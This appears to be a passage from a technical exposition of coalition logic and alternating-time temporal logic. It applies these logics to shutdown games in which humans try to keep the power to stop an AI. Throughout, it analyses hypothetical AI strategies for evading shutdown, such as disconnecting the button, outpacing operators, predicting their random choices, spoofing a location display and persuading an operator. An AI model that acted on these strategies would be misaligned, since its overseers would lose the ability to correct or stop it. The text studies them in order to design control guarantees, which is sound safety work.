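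The requirement on the operators works better alone than combined with the requirement on the AI. If ⟨H⟩¬breach is true, the AI cannot force a breach, and the humans do not depend on it to prevent one. The sealed, gated and manual sandboxes all pass, and the one with two exits fails. In the case of the hackers, the company would have to find its own means of defence to meet this requirement. It could achieve full Inability by weakening the AI's defence until that defence no longer guaranteed anything, but this would leave the company less safe.

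People should be able to decide some questions either way, such as whether an AI keeps running. The natural requirement for such questions is that the humans have Full Control. Full Control for the humans implies Full Inability for the AI, but the converse fails because in some games, such as matching pennies, neither player can force either outcome.

Even so, ⟨H⟩¬breach doesn't remove all leverage, because the humans may have to give up something they value to prevent a breach. In the shutdown game, they can keep the AI from disconnecting the button only by switching the AI off. If they badly need its work, they may tolerate a good deal before they do that, and a game form doesn't specify how much.

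## Whether humans act before or after the AI's move is known

In the shutdown game, everyone acts at the same time, so the humans can protect the button only by giving up the AI's work. If they could see what the AI was doing before they chose, they could let it work and press the button only when it started to disconnect it. What a coalition can guarantee therefore depends on whether it knows the others' choice when it acts.

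### Alpha- and beta-effectivity

A simpler game isolates the effect of timing. An AI runs on one of two servers, and the humans H can cut off one server. The AI stops if they cut off the server it is on and keeps running otherwise.

| Humans | AI on server 1 | AI on server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cut off server 1 | stopped | running |
| cut off server 2 | running | stopped |

If both sides choose at once, the humans cannot guarantee a stop, because each row contains "running". Acting first doesn't help either, since the AI can then pick the other server. If the humans act second, they can see which server the AI is on and cut it off.

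Let X be a set of outcomes. A coalition C is *alpha-effective* for X if it can force X in the sense used so far, with one joint action that works against everything. It is *beta-effective* for X if, for each joint action of the others, it has some joint action that leads to an outcome in X. Write a for a joint action of C, b for a joint action of the others, and o(a, b) for the outcome. The definitions then differ only in the order of "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀):

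- alpha: ∃a ∀b, o(a, b) is in X
- beta: ∀b ∃a, o(a, b) is in X

Alpha-effectivity implies beta-effectivity, because an action that works whatever the others do is an answer to each of their possible actions. The two-server game shows that the converse fails. The humans are beta-effective for "stopped", since they have an answer to each server the AI might choose, but they aren't alpha-effective for it.

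C is beta-effective for X exactly when the others cannot block X, meaning that they are not alpha-effective for its complement. If the others are alpha-effective for the complement, they have an action b that keeps the outcome outside X whatever C does, so C has no answer to b and is not beta-effective for X. Conversely, if C is not beta-effective for X, the others have some action to which C has no answer, and that action forces the complement of X.

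α-duality means that whenever one side cannot force a result, the other can force its negation. It therefore holds exactly when alpha- and beta-effectivity coincide. Pauly describes this property as determinacy. The two-server game is not determined when both sides choose at the same time.

A model can hide the value of seeing the AI's move if its outcomes do not record that move. The shutdown game has α-duality, although the humans benefit from letting the AI work and pressing only when necessary, because the states *run*, *cut* and *off* do not show what the AI did. Suppose the outcomes do record it, and the humans want the AI to keep running if it works and to stop if it disconnects the button. They cannot guarantee this when they act at the same time as the AI, because if both press, they may stop an AI that was working, and if either waits, the AI may disconnect the button and keep running.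 When they act second, they can guarantee it by waiting if the AI works and both pressing if it disconnects the button.

Two sides can have beta-powers that conflict, which cannot happen with alpha-powers. In the two-server game, the AI is beta-effective for "running" because it could avoid the cut if it saw which server the humans had chosen. The humans are likewise beta-effective for "stopped", but only one side can act second. If beta-powers were superadditive, the two sides together could force the AI to be both stopped and running. Coalition logic avoids this by defining ⟨C⟩φ through alpha-effectivity.

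The distinction came from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can gain by acting together. Aumann and Peleg (1960), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*, announced most of the results that Aumann (1961) later proved in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*. Aumann credited the basic ideas to his joint work with Peleg. He asked which payoffs a coalition can secure for its members, and thought that alpha-effectivity was at first sight the more straightforward notion. But he suspected that beta-effectivity would matter more, because it determines which payoffs are stable against coalitions when the players repeat a game indefinitely. Moulin and Peleg (1982) introduced the effectivity function in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, where they worked with the outcomes of votes instead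 of payoffs.

### Building the order of moves into the model

A game form can represent a player who acts second, even though its players formally choose at once. In the construction in *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power*, the second player chooses a rule for replying to the first player's move instead of a single move. With two servers, the humans have four such rules:

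| Humans' rule | AI on server 1 | AI on server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| always cut off server 1 | stopped | running |
| always cut off server 2 | running | stopped |
| cut off the AI's server | stopped | stopped |
| cut off the other server | running | running |

The third row contains only "stopped", so the humans are alpha-effective for "stopped" in the new game. More generally, if a coalition has an answer to every action of the others, it can combine these answers into one rule. Beta-power in the original game is therefore alpha-power in the game where the coalition replies.

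A turn-based model instead represents the order of moves with extra states. If the AI moves first, its choice leads to a state in which it is on server 1 or one in which it is on server 2, and only the humans have a choice there. The formula ⟨∅⟩⟨H⟩stopped is true in the initial state, meaning that whatever anyone does now, the humans will be able to force a stop in the next step. If the humans move first, the corresponding formula is ⟨H⟩⟨∅⟩stopped, meaning that the humans can make a stop inevitable. This formula is false because the AI can still choose the server that they left connected.

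In turn-based models, one agent determines each step alone, and Pauly shows that alpha- and beta-effectivity then coincide at every state. Modelling a process as a sequence of turns removes the case in which neither side can guarantee a result. This is convenient but risky, because a modeller who gives the humans the second turn has assumed that they know the AI's move before they act, which a safety analysis may need to establish.

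Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies*, make the order in which agents choose part of the formula. Their version of ATL attaches a list of all the agents to each strategic operator, and each agent chooses knowing the actions of those listed before it. They prove that for any fixed order, either a coalition can achieve its goal or the remaining agents can prevent it. They also prove that a coalition never loses power when its members move later relative to their opponents.

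The list can also put some members of a coalition before an opponent and others after. Suppose that cutting off a server requires both H1 and H2 to select it. In the order H1, A, H2, the AI can run on the server that H1 did not select, and H2 cannot cut it off alone. The humans can guarantee a stop only if both choose after the AI. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown protects against a mistake by one of them, but it makes the guarantee depend on how quickly the slower person reacts.

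### What acting second requires

Suppose the operators need forty seconds to locate the AI and cut off its server. If the AI takes at least a minute to move between servers, the operators can act second. If it can move in ten seconds, it may have left by the time the cut takes effect, so their choice no longer responds to its current position. If it can detect preparations for a cut and move in time, the AI acts second. In the last two cases, the operators have only their alpha-powers, which do not include a guaranteed stop. They would lose the guarantee even if their equipment and procedures had not changed since they tested them on a slower system.

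Better information can have the same effect as greater speed. Newman and colleagues show that, for the properties their logic can express, it makes no difference whether an agent moves after the others or knows their strategies in advance. An AI that has read the operators' emergency plan, or can predict which server they will cut off first, can therefore do as well as one that waits for them to act. Alpha-power already covers this case, because it requires an action that works against every choice the AI could make, including the one it would make if it knew the plan.

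The humans' information also has to be reliable. Suppose they rely on a display of the AI's location, and the AI controls both its location and the display. For any rule that tells them which server to cut off for each reading, the AI can produce a reading and run on a server that the rule leaves connected for that reading. So no such rule guarantees that the humans stop the AI, even though they act after it. It also isn't enough for the AI's policy to be fixed if the humans don't know what it is.

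A claim that people can respond to whatever an AI does is incomplete unless it gives a time limit and explains how they would know what the AI had done. Some observations are easier to protect from tampering than others. For example, operators might measure a server's power use with equipment the AI cannot reach, but this would help only if they could distinguish the AI's power use from that of other programs.

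### Tossing a coin

If the humans must choose without knowing which server the AI is on, they can choose at random. Suppose they cut off server 1 with probability p and server 2 with probability 1 − p. The AI then stops with probability p if it is on server 1 and 1 − p if it is on server 2, so the humans can guarantee only the smaller of the two. This is largest when p = 1/2, so by tossing a fair coin they stop the AI with probability 1/2 wherever it runs. The AI can prevent them from doing better by choosing its server with a fair coin toss too.

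This is an instance of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. When two players have directly opposed interests and finitely many actions, and both may randomise, the highest average result one player can guarantee equals the lowest average to which the other can limit them. It therefore doesn't matter who announces their probabilities first. But the outcome of the toss must stay secret until it is too late to respond. If the AI can predict the humans' random number generator, it can again avoid every cut.

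The members of a coalition may also need to share a coin. If H1 and H2 must both select the AI's server and each tosses a separate fair coin, they both select it with probability only 1/4. If they instead use one coin that they can both see and the AI cannot, the probability returns to 1/2. Aumann's definitions allow for this by letting a coalition randomise over its joint actions.

As Aumann notes, the minimax theorem makes alpha- and beta-effectivity coincide for two-player games when payoffs are averages over random choices. For larger games he gives a counterexample, in which players 1 and 2 form a coalition against player 3 and want to ensure that neither of them loses anything on average. The coalition and player 3 each choose between two options:

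| Coalition | Player 3 chooses left | Player 3 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| top | player 1 gains 1, player 2 loses 1 | both get 0 |
| bottom | both get 0 | player 1 loses 1, player 2 gains 1 |

If the coalition knows what player 3 will do, it can guarantee both members a payoff of 0. If it doesn't, playing top with any positive probability exposes player 2 to a loss, and playing bottom with any positive probability exposes player 1 to one. Randomising fails because the coalition must protect both payoffs and cannot offset a loss in one with a gain in the other. A single group of operators can face the same difficulty if it must keep two risks below separate limits.

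### Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure forcing

Suppose that the two-server game repeats until the AI stops, and the AI cannot leave the two servers. If the humans toss a coin in each round to choose a server, the AI survives each round with probability 1/2, whatever it has learned from earlier rounds. The chance of a stop within n rounds is therefore 1 − 2^(−n), or about 99.9 percent for ten rounds, and a stop takes two rounds on average. Yet no strategy makes a stop certain, because the AI might be on the other server every time.

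de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, analyse a game with the same structure, in which one player throws snowballs at one of two windows and the other stands behind one of them. They distinguish three senses in which a player can force a game to reach a target. Applied to humans trying to stop an AI, these are:

| Sense | What the humans have | Time until the AI stops |
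|---|---|---|
| sure | a strategy under which the AI always stops | at most a fixed number of rounds |
| almost-sure | a strategy under which it stops with probability 1 | no fixed limit, but a finite average |
| limit-sure | for any ε > 0, a strategy under which it stops with probability above 1 − ε | no fixed limit; if almost-sure forcing fails, no finite average either |

Each sense implies the ones below it. In the repeated two-server game, the humans can win almost surely but not surely. The AI can prevent a sure win just by choosing servers at random, because the humans might then miss every time.

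Another shutdown game separates the last two senses. The AI has a jammer that works for only one round. In each round the humans either attempt a shutdown or wait, while the AI either uses the jammer or saves it. An attempt succeeds if the AI saves the jammer. If the AI uses it during an attempt, the humans permanently lose their access. If the AI uses it while they wait, they can safely shut the AI down afterwards.

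Suppose the humans make an attempt with probability 1 percent in each round. Whichever round the AI uses the jammer in, it has only a 1 percent chance of catching an attempt. If it never uses the jammer, an attempt eventually succeeds. The humans therefore win with probability at least 99 percent, and they can get as close to 100 percent as they like by making attempts rarer. They cannot reach 100 percent, because humans who never make an attempt never win against an AI that saves its jammer. Rarer attempts also take longer to succeed. If the AI keeps saving the jammer, the humans need 100 rounds on average when they attempt with probability 1 percent, and 1,000 when they attempt with probability 0.1 percent. This game has the same structure as one that de Alfaro and colleagues call hide-or-run, in which a player must run home past an opponent who has a single snowball.

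If agents take turns and chance plays no part, all three senses coincide, and the probability of success that the humans can guarantee is either 0 or 1. Coalition logic and ATL use the sure sense, so they classify the humans in the repeated two-server game as unable to force a stop, even though the humans will almost certainly succeed. Probabilistic temporal logics can express the probability of success.

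Sure forcing suits a claim that operators can stop an AI by a deadline, especially where one failure would be irreversible or the AI might predict their random choices. Almost-sure forcing supports the claim that they will stop it eventually, which is useful if the AI can do little harm in the meantime. In the two-server game, the operators can guarantee only a probability of 1 − 2^(−n) of stopping the AI within n rounds. A limit-sure claim needs a stated failure rate and the corresponding waiting time.

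An almost-sure guarantee can also disappear if the AI has a small chance of escaping permanently. Suppose it escapes with probability e each time the humans cut off the wrong server. In each round, the humans stop the AI with probability 1/2 and it escapes with probability e/2, so they eventually stop it with probability 1/(1 + e). If e is 10 percent, this probability is about 91 percent, and further rounds cannot raise it.

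## Alternating-time temporal logic: forcing outcomes over time

Coalition logic's operator ⟨C⟩ covers a single step. Nesting it can cover any fixed number of steps, but cannot express that people can *eventually* stop an AI, or that they can *always* keep it out of some state. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) adds goals of this kind. Older temporal logics can express how a system will evolve. According to *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025), the ATL family can also express who can direct that evolution.

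### Concurrent game structures

Alur and colleagues evaluate ATL formulas in a *concurrent game structure*, which consists of:

- a finite set of agents, with at least one member
- a finite set of states
- a finite set of atomic sentences and, for each state, a list of those that are true there
- for each agent in each state, a finite number of available actions, and at least one
- a transition function, which assigns a next state to each state and each joint action available in it

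This amounts to attaching a game form to every state and using states as outcomes, as Pauly did, except that everything is finite. The shutdown game is a structure with three agents, three states and ten transitions. Eight transitions start in *run*. One starts in each of *cut* and *off*, because every agent has only an idle action in those states.

A *path* is an infinite sequence of states in which some joint action leads from each state to the next. In the shutdown game, a path that starts in *run* either stays there forever or at some point moves to *cut* or *off* and remains there.

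### Strategies and truth conditions

An agent's strategy assigns an available action to every finite sequence of states that may have occurred so far. Once each member of a coalition C has adopted a strategy, the only possible paths are those on which the members of C always follow their strategies, while all other agents take any actions available to them.

Suppose that H1 and H2 plan to wait for two rounds and both press in the third. Starting from *run*, this plan allows three paths:

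- run, run, run, off, off, … (the AI works in the first two rounds)
- run, cut, cut, … (it disconnects the button in the first round)
- run, run, cut, cut, … (it disconnects the button in the second round)

If both humans press immediately, the only possible path is run, off, off, and so on.

The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the members of C have strategies such that ψ holds on every path that these strategies allow from that state. Number the states of a path from 0, where state 0 is the present one. The temporal operators then have these conditions:

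| Formula | What must hold on every path that C's strategies allow |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ | φ is true in state 1 |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ | φ is true in at least one state |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ | φ is true in every state |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ) | ψ is true in some state, and φ is true in every state before it |

In *run*, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true because the humans can press immediately. Their plan to wait for two rounds would not guarantee *off*, but the formula requires only one plan that does. Once the AI has stopped, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F off is true for every coalition *C*, since the present counts as state 0.

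Alur and colleagues describe the same conditions as a game between a protagonist and an antagonist. In each round, the protagonist chooses actions for the members of C and the antagonist then chooses actions for everyone else, so ATL builds on alpha-effectivity.

### Some path, every path and the next step

CTL, a standard branching-time logic that ATL generalises, can express that a property holds on some path or on every path. ATL contains both as extreme cases, like "might" and "will" for a single step. All the agents together can produce any path, so ⟨⟨N⟩⟩ψ means that ψ holds on some path. The empty coalition excludes no paths, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ means that ψ holds on every path. In the state *run*, ⟨⟨N⟩⟩G run is true because the AI may work forever while the humans wait. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F off is false because that path never reaches *off*.

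Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, points out that the translation of "on some path" fails in several extensions of ATL, including those where agents have incomplete information. The translation of "on every path" works in all the variants he considers.

Coalition logic is the part of ATL that uses only X. The truth of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ depends only on the first action that each strategy prescribes, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ is true exactly when ⟨C⟩φ is. The complete axiom system that Jamroga gives for ATL therefore includes Pauly's axioms and adds others for G and U.

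### Collaborative and adversarial possibility

In Alur and colleagues' memory example, which comes from a machine called the Gigamax, the engineers' requirement expressed only collaborative possibility. In ATL it reads as follows, where *read* and *write* mean that processor a gains access to a memory cell:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨N⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨N⟩⟩F write)

Replacing N with a gives the adversarial version:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write)

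Similarly, a successful shutdown drill with a compliant AI exhibits one path to *off*, which establishes ⟨⟨N⟩⟩F off but not ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off.

Adversarial claims are also more likely to remain true when a component becomes part of a larger system. Alur and colleagues note that if a component can force φ whatever its environment does, it can still do so after engineers connect it to other components. A possibility that depends on the environment's cooperation may disappear, because the new components may block every path to φ. The adversarial guarantee holds only if the model of the environment covers everything the new components can do.

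### What a coalition cannot avoid

ATL has a second operator, ⟦C⟧, where ⟦C⟧ψ is defined as ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩¬ψ. This means that C has no strategy that guarantees that ψ fails, so C cannot avoid ψ. In *run*, ⟦A⟧F off is true because the AI has no strategy that guarantees it stays on forever. It may still stay on forever, since the humans may never press.

If a coalition can force ψ, the remaining agents cannot avoid it. As in coalition logic, the converse holds when agents take turns but can fail when they act simultaneously. In the repeated two-server game, for example, the humans cannot force a stop even though the AI cannot avoid one.

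Alur and colleagues illustrate both operators with a train and a gate controller who take turns. A train outside the gate may request entry, and the controller may grant the request, deny it or delay. A train with permission may enter or give the permission up. Whenever the train is outside without permission, these two formulas are true:

- ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G outside: the controller can keep the train out forever.
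- ⟦controller⟧G outside: the controller cannot force the train in.

CTL can express only that the train stays outside on some path, which leaves open who decides that it does.

The train cannot guarantee that it will ever enter, because the controller may refuse every request. Alur and colleagues therefore consider *fairness constraints*, which exclude paths on which an agent neglects certain actions forever. Under a strong constraint, a controller who has infinitely many opportunities to grant permission must grant it infinitely often, so the train can force its way in by asking repeatedly. A weak constraint applies only if the opportunity is always available from some point on. It doesn't guarantee entry, because each denial returns the train to a state where there is no request to grant. Similarly, if people can stop an AI only on the assumption that it eventually honours a repeated request,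 their guarantee depends on whether that assumption still applies when each refusal cancels the request.

We can also use ⟦C⟧ to state that no single component can violate φ. This condition is necessary for φ to hold permanently in a system, but Alur and colleagues observe that it isn't sufficient. In the shutdown game, let φ be ¬cut, meaning "the button has not been disconnected". No single agent can force *cut*, so ⟦A⟧G¬cut, ⟦H1⟧G¬cut and ⟦H2⟧G¬cut are all true in *run*. But the AI and H1 together can force *cut* in one step, which checking each agent separately doesn't reveal.

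### Computing which states satisfy a formula

Model checking finds the states of a given structure in which a formula is true. For ATL, it relies on one operation, Pre(C, S), which gives the set of states from which a coalition C can force the next state to lie in a set of states S. To compute it, a program checks each state for a joint action of C that leads into S whatever the other agents do.

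To evaluate ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ, the algorithm works backwards from the goal:

1. Let S be the set of states in which φ is true.
2. Add every state in Pre(C, S) to S.
3. Repeat step 2 until S stops growing.

After k repetitions, S contains exactly the states from which C can guarantee φ within k steps. For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ, the algorithm removes states instead:

1. Let S be the set of states in which φ is true.
2. Remove every state that is not in Pre(C, S).
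3. Repeat step 2 until S stops shrinking.

After k repetitions, S contains the states from which C can keep φ true for at least k more steps. The procedure for φ U ψ works like the one for F, except that it starts from the states where ψ is true and adds only states where φ is true. All three procedures terminate because there are finitely many states to add or remove.

For ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off in the shutdown game, S starts as {off}. The humans can force *off* from *run* by both pressing, and *off* leads only to itself, so Pre(H, {off}) is {run, off} and the algorithm adds *run*. The next round doesn't add *cut*, because *cut* leads only to itself. The set stops growing, and the formula is true in *run* and *off*.

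For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G¬off, S starts as {run, cut}. From *run*, neither of the AI's actions keeps the next state within this set, because both humans may press. The algorithm therefore removes *run*. From *cut*, the next state is certain to be *cut*, so {cut} is stable and the formula is true only there. Two other formulas show how much depends on the coalition:

| Formula | Starting set | After one round | After two rounds |
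|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | off | run, off | no change |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G¬off | run, cut | cut | no change |
| ⟨⟨H1⟩⟩F off | off | no change | no change |
| ⟨⟨{A, H1}⟩⟩G¬off | run, cut | no change | no change |

If H1 always waits, the AI can run forever, so *run* stays in the set for the coalition of A and H1.

The algorithm relies on two equivalences that Jamroga lists among the valid formulas of ATL:

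- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ

C can eventually reach φ if φ is true now or if C can move to a state from which it can reach φ. More than one set of states can satisfy this equivalence for F. For ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, the set {run, off} satisfies it, but so does the set of all three states, because the humans can "move" from *cut* to *cut*, which is already in the set. Including *cut* would count a shutdown that is always one step away and never happens. F therefore requires the smallest set that satisfies its equivalence, which is why the algorithm builds up from the goal. G requires the largest set that satisfies its own equivalence. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G¬off, the empty set also satisfies the equivalence but wrongly omits *cut*.

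A program can also extract a winning strategy by recording which joint action brought each state into the set. This strategy depends only on the current state. Jamroga proves that an ATL formula is true for agents with perfect memory exactly when it is true for agents with none. For formulas that contain other ATL formulas, the algorithm evaluates the innermost ones first and then treats them as atomic sentences. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions times the length of the formula.

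Jamroga applies the algorithm to three workers who operate a cargo rocket between London and Paris. Worker 1 can load, unload and launch, worker 2 can only unload, and worker 3 can load and refuel. Workers 1 and 3 can get the cargo to Paris from all twelve states of the model. Workers 1 and 2 can do so from only eight, since neither can refuel. Worker 3, acting alone, can keep the cargo in Paris forever from just one state, where the cargo is in Paris and the rocket is in London with an empty tank. Worker 3 then only has to refuse to refuel the rocket, an option that would be easy to miss in a list of what each worker can do.

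### Compound goals in ATL*

In ATL, every temporal operator must come directly after a strategic one. ATL*, which Alur and colleagues define in the same paper, drops this restriction, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ can apply to any combination of temporal goals.

Combining goals matters because, as in coalition logic, a group may be able to achieve each of two goals but not both. In *run*, the humans can keep the AI on for another round by waiting, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X¬off is true. They can also stop it by pressing the button, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true. But ⟨⟨H⟩⟩(X¬off ∧ F off) is false, because at least one of them has to wait to keep the AI on for another round, and the AI may use that round to disconnect the button.

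ATL can still express this particular goal by nesting its operators. When the AI is on, the compound formula is equivalent to ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X(¬off ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off). Jamroga similarly rewrites a goal in which two robots must bring a carriage to three positions in any order. The ATL version must spell out the possible orders, so its length grows exponentially with the number of positions.

Other compound goals have no ATL equivalent at all. Alur and colleagues give this example:

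⟨⟨a⟩⟩(FG¬request ∨ GF grant)

FG means "from some point on, always", and GF means "again and again, without end". The formula means that agent a has a strategy which ensures that either requests eventually stop for good or grants keep occurring forever. It could serve as a requirement on a service that must keep responding for as long as people keep asking.

Memory makes no difference in ATL, but it can be essential for compound goals. In Jamroga's example, a robot can either clean or make a delivery, and after each task it returns to the same starting state. If it chooses its action based only on the current state, it makes the same choice every time and never completes both tasks. A robot that remembers that it has cleaned can go on to make the delivery. An analysis that considers only memoryless strategies could therefore miss things that an AI with a record of its past can do.

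### Strategies with names

In both ATL and ATL*, the operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ introduces strategies without naming them, so the rest of the formula cannot refer back to them. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2010), in *Strategy logic*, use variables that stand for strategies. Their logic covers games in which two players take turns. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, extend the idea to any number of agents who act simultaneously. They separate the choice of a strategy from its assignment to an agent. If ∃x means "there is a strategy x", ∀z means "for every strategy z", and (a, x) means "agent a follows x", then ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off becomes:

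∃x ∃y ∀z (H1, x)(H2, y)(A, z) F off

Small changes to this formula express different requirements. Assigning x to both humans requires a single set of instructions that works when both follow it, and in *run* "press" is such a set. Moving ∃y after ∀z lets H2's strategy depend on the AI's. Mogavero and colleagues prove that, for formulas with a single goal, H2's choice at any point need only depend on the AI's choice at that same point, not on the AI's plans for the future. The changed order therefore gives H2 only the advantage of moving second in each round.

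Strategy logic can also express that a game has a Nash equilibrium, a choice of one strategy for each agent such that no agent could do better by changing only its own. If each agent has a goal that it either achieves or doesn't, an equilibrium requires that any agent who could achieve its goal by switching strategies already achieves it. ATL* cannot state this, because it requires changing one agent's strategy while holding the others' fixed, and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ leaves the other agents free to act as they like. Mogavero and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors repeated until somebody wins. This game has no equilibrium in strategies without randomness, because an agent who fails to win could always have won with a different strategy against the same opposing strategy.

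Holding a strategy fixed is also useful when people want a single plan that is both safe and useful. Alur and colleagues had already proposed a *game logic* that separates "C has strategies" from "on some path" and "on every path". They showed that ATL* cannot express, for example, that an agent has one strategy that allows both a path on which p always holds and a path on which q always holds. Strategy logic can express this kind of requirement too. For the shutdown game, one might ask for a plan that protects the button from any AI but lets a cooperative AI keep working:

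∃x ∃y (∀z (H1, x)(H2, y)(A, z) G¬cut ∧ ∃z (H1, x)(H2, y)(A, z) G run)

In *run*, each half of the formula is true on its own, but the whole formula is false. When everyone acts at once, the only plan that protects the button from every AI also stops a cooperative AI in the first round.

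## Keeping a shutdown option open over time

The statement that humans can shut an AI down may mean that they can do so now, or that they will still be able to after it has worked for a year. ATL separates such readings by nesting one strategic operator inside another. In the state *run* of the shutdown game, where H is the coalition of both humans, five plausible readings have different truth values:

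| Formula | Meaning | True in *run*? |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | the humans can stop the AI | yes |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | whatever anyone does, the humans will always be able to stop it | no |
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | the humans can ensure that they will always be able to stop it | yes |
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(run ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off) | the humans can keep it running and always be able to stop it | no |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | the AI can ensure that the humans will always be able to stop it | yes |

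The humans can stop the AI in *run* and, trivially, in *off*, but not in *cut*. Whether the longer formulas hold therefore depends on who can keep the world out of *cut*.

The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off describes a *permanent option*. A single path into *cut* makes it false, and the system follows such a path if H2 waits while the AI disconnects the button. Alur and colleagues use the same pattern to define a *receptive* system, which can still meet its requirements from any point it may reach, whatever its environment does.

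⟨⟨H⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off holds only because the humans can both press in the first round. This takes the world to *off*, where they count as able to stop the AI because it has already stopped. In this game, the formula therefore establishes only that the humans can stop the AI immediately, although it reads like a guarantee of lasting control.

Requiring the AI to stay in *run* excludes this trivial solution and gives a formula for *safe operation*, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(run ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off). The formula is false because the AI leaves *run* if both humans press the button, and if either waits, the AI may disconnect the button and remove their option to shut it down.

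The AI, by contrast, can preserve the humans' option by working in every round. So if the humans let it run, the AI determines whether they keep that option.

The humans have to change the game to gain a permanent option. If nobody can disconnect the button, all five formulas are true. If H1 can disconnect it but the AI can't, the humans have safe operation, because H1 can leave it connected, but not a permanent option, because H1 might disconnect it. Safe operation is usually the more reasonable requirement, since people may have good reasons to dismantle a button themselves. But it assumes that H1 cooperates, so it doesn't protect against an AI that can persuade H1 to disconnect the button.

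### Revocable and irrevocable strategies

Suppose nobody can disconnect the button. The humans can then achieve safe operation by always waiting, since in every round they could still press. But if they always wait, the AI never stops. Both can be true in ATL because the inner ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ lets the humans abandon their strategy and choose another. *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* (Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, 2007) calls such strategies *revocable* and proposes an alternative in which agents must keep to the strategies they choose.

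The example has one agent and a resource. The agent can leave the resource alone, which changes nothing, or take it, which gives it to her for one step before she loses it for good. In ATL, she has a strategy that ensures she can always take the resource, but the strategy is never to take it. The humans in the original shutdown game have the opposite problem, because they can be sure of keeping their option only by using it at once.

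Under the irrevocable reading, we evaluate ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ as follows:

1. Choose a strategy for each member of C.
2. Delete all the other actions of C's members from the model.
3. Evaluate ψ, including any strategic operators inside it, in the reduced model.

Safe operation then becomes impossible, even if nobody can disconnect the button. Under any strategy that keeps the AI running forever, the two humans never press in the same round, so step 2 deletes their means of stopping it. Ågotnes and colleagues prove more generally that agents who have committed to a strategy have no choices left, so we can remove them from the inner operators. The formula for safe operation becomes ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(run ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F off), which requires the AI both to run forever and to be certain to stop.

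Memory matters under this reading, although it makes no difference in ATL. Suppose the humans want to wait for one round and press in the next, which we can write as ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X(run ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X off). Both rounds start in *run*, where a strategy without memory always prescribes the same action, so the humans can carry out the plan only if they commit to a strategy with memory. Ågotnes and colleagues handle strategies with memory by first unfolding the model into a tree in which every history is a separate state.

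Ågotnes and colleagues do not regard the ATL reading as wrong. They interpret revocable strategies as intentions that agents are free to give up, and consider irrevocable ones more natural for an automatic controller. The revocable reading suits operators who review an AI every hour and can change their minds. But if a company hands the button to a program that never presses it, the program would still have a shutdown option under the revocable reading, though in practice nobody could use it.

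Standard ATL releases all agents from their strategies at each new strategic operator, and the irrevocable version releases none. Brihaye and colleagues introduced a middle way in 2009, ATL with strategy contexts. A context records the strategies currently in force. Each strategic operator gives new strategies to the agents it names and leaves everyone else's in force, and a separate operator releases agents from their strategies.

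The difference shows when the inner operator names only one of the humans. With a button that nobody can disconnect, the three versions give these results in *run*:

| Formula | Standard ATL | Irrevocable strategies | Strategy contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(run ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off) | true | false | true |
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(run ∧ ⟨⟨H1⟩⟩F off) | false | false | true |

The lower formula is true with strategy contexts because H2 can press in every round while H1 waits. Stopping the AI takes both humans, so it keeps running, but H1 can stop it in any round by pressing too. In standard ATL, the inner operator frees H2 to wait, so H1 has no guarantee. With irrevocable strategies, H1 has to keep waiting. H1 can therefore control shutdown alone only as long as H2 keeps pressing, and a safety analysis should list this as an assumption.

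### Deadlines

The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off sets no time limit. In a finite model with n states, a coalition that can force an outcome can do so within n − 1 rounds, because the algorithm for F adds at least one state in each repetition until it stops. But if people need the AI to stop within ten minutes, this bound is too large to guarantee that in a model with a million states.

Let ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F≤k φ mean that C can guarantee φ within k rounds. We can define it with operators that ATL already has:

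- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F≤0 φ is φ.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F≤k+1 φ is φ ∨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X⟨⟨C⟩⟩F≤k φ.

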